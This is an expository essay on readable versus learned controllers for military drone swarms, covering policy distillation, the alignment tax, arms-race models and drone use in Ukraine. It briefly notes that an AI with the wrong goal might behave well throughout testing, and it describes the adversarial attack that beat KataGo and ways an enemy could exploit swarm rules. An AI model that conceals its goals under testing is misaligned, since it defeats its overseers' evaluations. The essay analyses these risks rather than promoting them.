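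Control lies somewhere between the two. In still air, the same command from the same state has almost the same effect every time. A precise controller can exploit that regularity, and in racing few controllers come close to the best. But designers mostly score controllers in a simulator, whose errors hide small differences between controllers much as noise does. In some tasks, many controllers also perform about equally well. Faster turns would barely shorten the search for the vehicle, for example, so a great many controllers would finish at nearly the same time.

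Applying the theory to control is an extrapolation, because the theory's proofs concern predictions on a fixed set of data. A controller's action determines what it senses next, so two controllers that agree on almost every reading may end up in different places.

Camera images are the hardest case for readable controllers, since a rule about a single pixel is meaningless. In 2018, Rudin proposed a network whose last layer compares parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A reviewer can see which examples determined the output, but ordinary network layers still compute the features used in the comparison.

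Several recent controller designs use a network to extract features and a simpler model to make decisions from them. *ReShap* (2026) uses a network to turn game images into a short list of features, then fits decision trees and other simple models to those features. *ConceptTree* (2026), for robots that handle objects, applies a tree to concepts that a network has learned to recognise. A person can change one concept and recompute the decision, which helps to explain the robot's choice. However, if a network mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle, a tree that uses its output will apply its rules correctly to false information.

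### Copying a network into a tree

Engineers can also train an opaque controller and then replace it with a readable copy, a process known as distillation. The copy is often a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the sensor readings, such as whether the forbidden zone is less than 50 metres away. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which gives an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for this called VIPER:

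1. Run the trained network and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree. Its mistakes lead it into situations that the network rarely reached.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those situations, and add the answers to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

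Without steps 3 and 4, the tree would never learn to recover from its own errors. A drone that copied only perfect flights, for instance, would have no examples of how to get back on course after drifting a metre off it.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is costly. The weight of a situation *s* is

V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*),

where V(*s*) is the total reward that the network expects from *s* onwards, Q(*s*, *a*) is what it expects if it first takes action *a*, and the minimum is over all the actions available. Suppose that the network expects 100 points in two situations. In open country, the worst action still leaves 98 points, so the weight is 2. Beside the hospital, it leaves 20, so the weight is 80, and the record counts 40 times as much. With this weighting, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a tree that played the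 video game Pong perfectly. An earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967.

The Pong network worked from images, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers that had already been extracted. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a readable controller can work from raw camera images.

The tree replaces the network rather than explaining it, so reviewers read the controller that will fly, and Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations no longer applies. They still have to find out how much worse the tree performs than the network it copies.

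### How much the copies lose

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten trained networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves.

| Simulated task | Network's score | Tree's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 | −2% |
| Swim | 355 | 355 | None |
| Land a spacecraft, with engines on or off | 149 | 233 | +56% |
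| Land a spacecraft, with adjustable engines | 262 | 236 | −10% |
| Run on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 | −44% |
| Walk on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 | −54% |

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the first landing network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, as the e-puck state machines did. The heavy losses came on the legged robots, which have 17 sensor readings and six joints to drive at once. Ringer and Tokic attribute these losses to the limit on the number of leaves. Bastani and colleagues' tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes, nearly 4,900 of them leaves, and scored 4,014, only 4% below the network's 4,189. However, that network was less than half as good as the later one, and a mediocre controller may be easier to copy.

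*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, with about 40,000 copies in the form of trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple tasks, but on average fell short of them on simulated robots and video games. The number of sensor readings best predicted how simple a good copy could be. Some fairly simple copies solved HalfCheetah, which has 17 readings, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. The standard for "solved" can be modest, since HalfCheetah's threshold was 3,000 points, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network scored.

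A tree gave the best balance on Pong, and a small neural network gave the best balance on the landing task. The trade-off in these experiments was therefore more between performance and size than between trees and networks. A regulation that required explicit logic but did not limit size would allow a tree of nearly 10,000 nodes, which is too large for anyone to understand.

Engineers can shrink a tree after copying a network into it. Ringer and Tokic's best method removes the branches that the controller uses least, runs the smaller tree, and restores them if the score falls too far. For the spacecraft with adjustable engines, it cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the score fell from 90% to 78% of the network's. The scores varied widely from run to run, and some intermediate trees did much worse.

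Engineers would need to use this method carefully on a safety-critical swarm, where the least-used branches include those for emergencies. A search drone may need the rule for turning back from the hospital on only one flight in 50. If the score barely penalises a brief intrusion, the method could delete that rule. Engineers would have to protect such branches or add the requirement to the acceptance test.

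### Copies of controllers that work together

A network trained in a group has learned to work with other networks, but its decision-tree copy has to work with other copies. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents for this reason. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, five simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid sent one another coded messages while searching for three targets. The copies agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions, compared with 78.2% when they used only the drones' raw readings. The improvement came from 50 hand-designed quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in radio range, so the trees depended on the kind of meaningful data that Rudin assumes.

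Even with 97.9% agreement, the trees and the networks make different decisions about four times per drone over a flight of 200 steps. In the worst case, each disagreement could lead to an accident, and the study's mathematical limit on the difference in risk is too loose to be useful. The simulation results were more reassuring, with an estimated collision chance of 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks. The chance of capturing all three targets was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. About two-thirds of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others in radio range, so the trees copied the networks least faithfully where the drones interacted most.

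Readable controllers might justify some loss of performance if they coped better with unfamiliar conditions, as several studies had concluded. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined the experiments in four papers and found that neural networks could do as well after simple changes to their training. These included using smaller networks, giving them the same few inputs as the readable programs, and rewarding safer behaviour, such as driving slowly. Hasselmann and colleagues expected something similar for swarms when they proposed building regularisation into evolutionary methods. Both papers suggest that much of the advantage comes from limits on the design, which can also be applied to networks, rather than from readability itself.

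### Designing a readable swarm directly

In *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2021), each robot's controller is a table that gives the probability of each action in each situation the robot can sense. The table was not copied from a network. In the simplest of the four simulated tasks, the robots have to gather. Each robot senses only how many neighbours it has, from zero to seven, and either moves or stays still, so the whole controller is eight probabilities.

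The difficulty is that a robot can't measure how well the swarm is doing. Coppola and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They simulated 500 swarms with random tables and recorded what each robot sensed and how well the swarm did.
2. They trained a neural network to estimate the swarm's score from the share of robots in each situation, and searched for the situations that raised the estimate. For gathering, these were the situations with at least one neighbour.
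3. From the same records, they estimated how often a robot passes from one situation to another, separating changes that its own action causes from changes that its surroundings cause.
4. They chose the table that makes the desired situations most likely, using PageRank, the formula that Google developed for ranking web pages.

The neural network helps with the design but is not part of the finished controller. In three of the four tasks, the tables performed as well as those found by an evolutionary algorithm. Evolution needed 500 simulations per generation, and 100 to 300 generations on the gathering tasks. In the fourth task, a harder form of gathering, the method did worse because each robot tried to improve its own chance of finding a neighbour and explored too little. When Coppola and colleagues added the method's best table to each generation of the evolutionary search, the search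 improved faster on all four tasks.

The evolutionary algorithm also searched for tables, so these results do not show how much performance is lost by using a readable controller. The method's main limitation is the range of problems it can handle. A table needs a limited number of distinct situations and actions. A robot that senses whether it has neighbours in each of four directions has 16 situations, but with 16 directions it would have 65,536. The method also handles delayed effects badly, as in foraging, where the food near the nest runs out first. Finally, it estimates the effect of other robots from swarms with random tables, although the robots will behave differently once they all have the finished table.

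In return, reviewers can look for traps. Under the finished table for gathering, a robot with one to four neighbours never moves, so small groups can form and never merge. In the foraging task, if every robot senses the largest measurable fall in the food supply, they all stay at the nest and the swarm never recovers. These checks start from the situations one robot can face, so they avoid searching every state of the swarm, but Coppola and colleagues warn that they may miss some traps.

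### Whether reading a controller helps people

Understanding a controller can mean working out its next action by hand or grasping it as a whole. The drone trees in the target search were up to 15 questions deep, so a patient reviewer could follow any one decision, but each tree had about 1,800 questions in total, too many for anyone to keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes VIPER's larger trees as explicit but too deep for people to work through.

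Kohler and colleagues cite older user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. Their own experiments involved no people. The researchers measured how long a computer takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the length of the program, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Trees chose actions faster, but small networks sometimes had shorter programs. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) counts rules. Its controller for Seaquest has two to four readable rules that choose among neural skills, whereas an earlier, fully readable controller had 16. The smaller count excludes the skills. On a search drone, a reviewer might learn from such rules when the "avoid the hospital" skill takes over, but not whether that skill works.

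In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see the model's formula and others only its output. Those who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This result may not apply to expert reviewers who have weeks to examine a drone's rules, but it is a reason to test whether they catch errors instead of assuming that they will.

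The benefit of readable logic is clearer after someone has found an error. Bastani and colleagues copied a neural network's play into a 31-node decision tree, which played a simplified Pong perfectly in trials. A checking program then found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Because the researchers could read the tree, they could study the failure and fix it by adding one question at the top. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that case, so the copying had probably introduced the fault, but the researchers could not tell whether the network had other faults.

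Studies of controllers usually test understanding by asking people to predict an agent's behaviour. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watch two simulated search-and-rescue agents, read an explanation and choose an agent's next move. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which people watch a robot and then predict its route in a new setting. Both tests concern a single agent's behaviour. A useful test for the 20 search drones would have people predict how many will reach the gap beside the hospital together.

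In one of Coppola and colleagues' tasks, the robots had to gather, but they always drove forward and could only choose how sharply to turn, which should have made gathering hard. They formed stable groups anyway, because the automatic repulsion that prevents collisions balanced their forward drive and held them in place. The table of probabilities that set each robot's choices contained no instruction to stop, so a single robot's rules may reveal little about how the group will behave.

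### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a trained network computes internally. Researchers look for internal signals that track something meaningful, then alter a signal and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that eleven of a network's channels tracked the position of its goal. Changing these channels let them partly steer the simulated agent to a different place. They also found that the network pursued different goals in different circumstances, which a reviewer would want to know before the network was fielded.

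Training can make a network easier to analyse in parts. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced modularity and community detection for functionally interpretable reinforcement learning*, penalised connections between distant parts of a network. In a simple grid world, the network split into two modules, one for movement along each axis, and the researchers confirmed each module's role by altering the weights. Kohler and colleagues suggest applying their own measures of interpretability to such networks.

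For a search drone, engineers could look for a signal that tracks the distance to the hospital's airspace, change it in a simulator and check that the drone turns earlier or later. They might also learn which sensors affect the turn and concentrate their tests on those. This would be useful evidence about an opaque controller, and it weakens R2 a little, but it would not be a guarantee, because another part of the network could override the signal in untested conditions. Both published examples also concern single agents in small simulated worlds. Some of Geles and colleagues' racing networks coordinated well only with the partners they had trained with, and an engineer who examined one network alone could easily miss this.

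## Who bears the cost of assurance in a military competition

Designers who limit themselves to readable controllers still give up performance on some tasks. Under premise E2, this loss matters, and in war the fear is that a rival who accepted no such limit would field a better swarm and win. AI safety researchers call a similar loss the "alignment tax", meaning the performance, money or time given up to make an AI system safe instead of merely capable.

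### The alignment tax and its three kinds

The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano wanted a word for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning the system would eliminate all of its performance. Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, paying can include coordination, so that competitors all bear the tax together.

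*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax on a language model as its score on general tasks before safety training minus its score afterwards. The equivalent for swarms is

tax = score of the best unrestricted controller − score of the best inspectable one.

A negative tax means that the restriction improved performance, as it did on the real e-pucks. Researchers disagree about whether making language models safer always reduces their performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety tuning will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming a loss. The swarm experiments support the second approach, because the tax was negative on the e-pucks and positive on the racing drones.

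Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

| Kind of tax | On a language model | On a swarm limited to inspectable controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Lower scores after alignment | Slower flight or fewer successful missions |
| Development | Researchers, computing and paid human feedback | Experts who write modules and check proofs |
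| Time to deployment | Months of further training and evaluation | Time to build and check the modules |

Leike suggests expressing lost performance as a tax, the extra computing needed to recover it. If a model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For swarms, the tax can be counted in extra missions. Suppose a learned swarm succeeds in 90% of missions and a modular one in 80%. For 100 successes, the learned swarm needs about 111 missions and the modular one 125, so the tax is 12.5%. An army with plenty of cheap drones could fly the extra missions if it had time for a second attempt, which a search for a lost vehicle usually allows but an interception doesn't.

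The other two taxes may fall on the learned swarm instead. Leike measures delay against an unaligned model that a company could sell, and reports that alignment took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. For swarms, the right baseline depends on how much evidence the authorities demand. If they let learned swarms fly with little evidence, readable ones look slow and expensive. If they demand the same evidence from both, the developers of a learned swarm have to spend time and money gathering it again after every update, because retraining resets their count of clean trials.

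### Where the comparison fails

A swarm's limits are often physical quantities, so engineers can measure how close each drone came to the hospital's airspace and how much performance they gave up to keep it farther away. Christiano was concerned with what an AI system is trying to do, which is harder to measure because a system with the wrong goal might behave well throughout a test. It is therefore easier to measure how much performance is lost by making a swarm safe than by aligning a general AI system, at least for requirements such as avoiding collisions. This advantage disappears for an armed swarm that has to recognise military targets.

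The pressure to avoid the tax also differs between commerce and war. Leike argues that a 10% performance tax may be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch suppliers. A commander can't switch to the enemy's swarm, but the enemy can attack any weakness that the restriction leaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) predicts that developers will adopt safety techniques more readily when these add little complexity and barely reduce capability. For a swarm, the people harmed by reduced capability may not be the ones who benefit from the restriction. When a cautious swarm turns back, soldiers lose a mission, while civilians near the hospital gain most of the safety.

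### When a rival's progress leads to cuts in safety

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety uses up performance, so the state's performance in the race is

k = *x* − *s*.

The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both sides. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a rival who succeeds safely is worth 1 − η. The number η, between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the states. State 1 wins with probability

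e<sup>*m*k₁</sup> / (e<sup>*m*k₁</sup> + e<sup>*m*k₂</sup>),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is very large, the state with slightly better performance almost always wins.

Take a very decisive race in which both states know that the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other state can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)*s*. Overtaking brings no gain as long as

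*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − η)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/η.

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety *s* that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Disaster risk with low enmity (η = 0.2) | Disaster risk with high enmity (η = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

The states cut safety when they are bitter enemies, nearly level, and in a race that a small lead decides. If any of these conditions is missing, they keep the technology safe. For example, when luck matters more than small improvements, giving up safety gains them little.

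A state's beliefs about a rival's progress can matter as much as the progress itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American missile programme of the 1950s as an example. In 1957, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own missiles. It learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, by which time it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Fear that an enemy already has unrestricted learned swarms could have a similar effect, and nobody can tell what sort of controller a drone runs by watching it fly.

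Models of races differ on which position is most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers states that must decide whether to use a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. It finds that a highly hostile state slightly behind its rival will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A state that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

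*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development and responded strongly to their rival's choices. The analysis included 338 people. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned the player more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, people with a 90% maximum did not choose safety significantly more often than those with a 60% maximum. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

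The best predictor of whether a participant chose unsafe development was whether the opponent had just done so. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the participant's odds of choosing unsafely by 80–90%. Falling behind seemed to have a similar but weaker effect. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and participants risked only their own winnings.

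In most of these models, a disaster hurts everyone in the race. The harm from a swarm's failures is less evenly shared. If the drones crash into friendly troops, the side that fielded them suffers all the harm and has a reason to invest in assurance whatever its enemy does. If they strike civilians, neither army may suffer much. The models fit best when a failure could start or widen a war, since both sides would suffer.

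### Why rivals sometimes hold back

Competitors who meet repeatedly can also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, with α larger than β. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

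If two level firms both develop at full speed, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If they keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Both firms prefer the slower pace when the risk of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at 60% of full speed, the threshold is a 4% yearly chance of disaster. Below that level of risk, racing is the stable outcome. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. At high levels, racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

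Fudenberg and Koh think that their results may extend to AI competition between the United States and China, but armies usually hide much more than companies. A credible public commitment may therefore be useful. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. In their model, adding competitors makes the race riskier. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the prize to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

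A government could publish its testing standard for swarms and let allies inspect the evidence. That would show what its own side does, but it still could not check the enemy's controllers. The risk that a bad swarm poses to the enemy fielding it may also be too small to make restraint attractive.

### How cheaper safety can become more performance

A safety improvement does not necessarily make the finished system safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which developers choose a combination of safety and performance along a curve. A breakthrough raises the safety available at every level of performance. Developers may then choose higher performance and lose some or all of the added safety, which economists call risk compensation. With seatbelts, riskier behavior offsets only part of the benefit,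 but competition between developers can offset all of it.

A limit on performance can prevent commanders from trading away all of a safety improvement for speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swarm's failure rate rises with the square of its speed, and that a new monitor halves the rate at every speed. A commander who keeps the old speed gets half as many failures, while one who flies 41% faster gets about as many as before, because 1.41² is about 2. But if the motors allow only 10% more speed, the rate cannot exceed 0.5 × 1.1², or about 60% of the old one, so even a commander who flies as fast as possible has fewer failures. Modeling Cooperation similarly finds that small safety improvements help most when developers were already operating at the edge of what the technology can do. It concludes that an increase in total risk is possible in theory but highly unlikely in practice.

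Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a single number for the size of the tax. A developer spends X<sub>p</sub> on performance *p* and X<sub>s</sub> on safety, and

*p* = B X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, *s* = A X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> *p*<sup>−θ</sup>,

where *s* now stands for the odds of avoiding a disaster, and α and β show how well each kind of spending pays off. The number θ sets the tax. If it is large, every gain in performance makes safety much harder. If it is zero or negative, there is no tax, as may be true of self-driving cars if buyers want only those that are both safe and capable.

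If a developer doubles both budgets, the odds of avoiding a disaster, *s*, change by a factor of 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. When α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5, but if θ is 2 they fall by 29% even though safety spending has doubled.

The size of a subsidy matters if a government wants to cover its developers' assurance costs. In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to the somewhat more careful developer, because its rivals may cut safety to keep up. These results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, not from general proofs. The model's subsidy also lowers the price of something developers can use for either safety or performance. A government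 that pays for swarm test ranges has more control over how its money is used, though a developer could still move its own testing budget into faster flight.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose that a commander can choose between two swarms for the same mission. All the numbers are invented.

| | Learned swarm | Modular swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeed | 90% | 80% |
| Serious failures, at most | 1% | 0.1% |

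Count one success as 1 and let one serious failure cost C. The learned swarm is then worth 0.9 − 0.01C per mission and the modular one 0.8 − 0.001C. The learned swarm is better if

C < (0.9 − 0.8) / (0.01 − 0.001) ≈ 11.

The higher-performing swarm is the better choice if a serious failure does less than about 11 times as much harm as a success does good. A commander defending a town against missiles may well value success enough to choose it, since each interception could save many people. A commander looking for an abandoned truck beside a hospital would probably choose the modular swarm.

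The answer depends heavily on how the commander treats uncertainty. The 1% is an upper bound, like the one testers get from 299 missions without a failure, and the real rate may be much lower. Someone who considered every failure rate equally likely before those missions would estimate an average rate of 1 in 301, or about 0.33%, after them.

| Failure rate assumed for the learned swarm | Where the figure comes from | The learned swarm is better if C is below |
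|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | Upper bound after 50 clean missions | 1.7 |
| 1% | Upper bound after 299 clean missions | 11 |
| 0.33% | Average estimate after 299 clean missions | 43 |
| 0.1% | Same rate as the modular swarm | Any value |

The modular swarm's 0.1% figure needs just as much scrutiny. Establishing it from test flights alone would take 2,995 missions without a failure. If testers had flown only 299 missions with each swarm and seen no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1% for both, and the learned swarm would be the better choice however severe the consequences of a failure. The argument for the modular swarm therefore depends on other evidence, such as a proof that each drone stops in time, but that proof does not cover failures of the group.

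If a monitor prevented four out of five of the learned swarm's serious failures but lowered its success rate to 88%, the choice would change again, and the learned swarm would be better up to a C of 80.

The commander may also ignore harm to other people. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the result a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough to benefit society. Suppose that the commander counts a successful mission as a gain of 1 and a serious failure as a loss of 5, but that the loss is 200 once harm to civilians is included. A crude network that succeeds in 80% of missions and fails seriously in the other 20% is worth −0.2 to the commander, who does not deploy it. If it improves to 90% success and 1% serious failure, it is worth 0.85 to the commander, who now deploys it. With harm to civilians included, it is worth −1.1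 per mission, which is worse than not flying at all, while the modular swarm would be worth 0.6. The safer network does more harm because it is now good enough for a commander who ignores the harm to civilians to use.

### Weapons that soldiers will not use

A swarm contributes nothing when commanders keep it on the ground. If they sent the modular swarm on every mission, the learned swarm would lose its advantage once distrust led them to hold it back from more than 11% of missions, because 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system faced the same problem, since pilots might have switched it off after a false alarm.

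Unreliable weapons also endanger their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. An American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar in the same campaign. These cases support investing in assurance, but not necessarily in readable controllers, because Patriot ran conventional software rather than a neural network.

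Trust also depends on performance. Russian jamming of satellite navigation cut the hit rate of Ukraine's American-made Excalibur guided shells to below 10%, and Ukraine stopped using them, according to a 2024 report in *The Washington Post* based on Ukrainian assessments. The shells had passed their tests, but jamming changed the conditions they had been tested in. Soldiers are more likely to judge a swarm by whether it has worked for them than by reading its code, so an inspectable swarm that keeps missing will not earn their trust either.

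### Autonomy and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the strongest support for the claim that restrictions cause armies to lose battles. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small remotely piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. One major cause was jamming, which cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated the same year that drones able to navigate autonomously hit their targets 70–80% of the time, against 10–20% for those that needed constant manual control.

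If those figures are roughly right, an army that banned autonomy would give up a great deal. The restriction at issue here is narrower. Much of the gain comes from software that keeps a drone flying towards its target after the radio link fails. That software can control flight without a neural network, though it usually needs one to recognise the target in a camera image. In the invented example, replacing a piloted drone with a modular swarm raises the success rate by 65 percentage points, from 15% to 80%, and the learned swarm adds another 10.

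Besides using autonomy, both sides flew drones controlled through long optical fibres, which left no radio link to jam. Cables would be impractical for most swarms, but these drones show that an army can recover much of the effectiveness lost to jamming without putting a learned controller in charge.

Swarms played a small part. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and at most eight. The drones coordinated when each would strike, but a person had to authorise the attack. This is evidence of combat use, but it includes no comparison with a simpler controller.

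The case for learned controllers is stronger where speed matters. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones cruise at about 185 km/h, and Ukraine has sent small interceptor drones to chase them. Most of an interceptor's speed comes from its motors and airframe, which any competent controller can use. A learned controller might help in the last seconds, especially against a turning target, and the racing results make such an advantage plausible. Nobody has published a combat comparison of learned and conventional controllers that would show how large it is.

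Both sides have also changed frequencies, jammers and drone software within weeks. At that pace, the modular swarm may be worth using despite its lower performance, if reviewers really can retest only the part that changed.

### What an enemy can learn from a controller

An enemy who can predict a swarm can exploit it. Under the hand-written rules for the search, each drone turns back 50 metres short of the hospital's airspace, so an enemy who learned this would hide the vehicle inside that strip. Each drone also moves away from any other drone within 30 metres, so an enemy could push the swarm off its search pattern by radioing false position reports.

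Keeping the code secret helps only for a while, because the enemy may capture a drone or work out the rules by watching many flights. But designers can make a swarm unpredictable without making its controller unreadable. Suppose there are four routes into the search area and the enemy can jam only one. Once the enemy notices that the drones always take the same route, it can jam that route every time. If the drones instead choose a route at random each time, they avoid the jammer three times in four, even if the enemy has read the rule. Chocolate's state machines already contain chance conditions of this kind, although its designers did not intend them for deception.

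A learned controller can be exploited even if it is hard to read. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though even amateurs could beat it. It had found positions in which KataGo treated a ring of stones as safe when it was about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked Go program without a computer's help during play.

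KataGo's developers and other researchers then trained networks on such positions. These networks resisted the known attack, but in a 2024 study newly trained opponents still beat every defence the researchers tried. No swarm can train as a Go program does, by playing millions of practice games under exactly the rules it will meet in competition. An enemy with a captured drone could copy its controller into a simulator and search for a similar weakness without understanding how the network worked.

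The same search works against readable rules, and may be easier because the enemy knows where to look. The two kinds of controller differ more in how they can be repaired. Bastani and colleagues could prove that their repaired decision tree for Pong never lost, whereas the Go researchers could only retrain and test again. An undiscovered weakness also changes the averages in the decision example. If an enemy's trick cut the learned swarm's success rate from 90% to 40%, a 20% chance that the enemy had already found it would bring the average down to 80%, the same as the modular swarm's, even before counting serious failures. The modular swarm's average would also have to be lowered to allow for tricks that work against it, and no published experiment measures how often an enemy finds a weakness in either kind of swarm.
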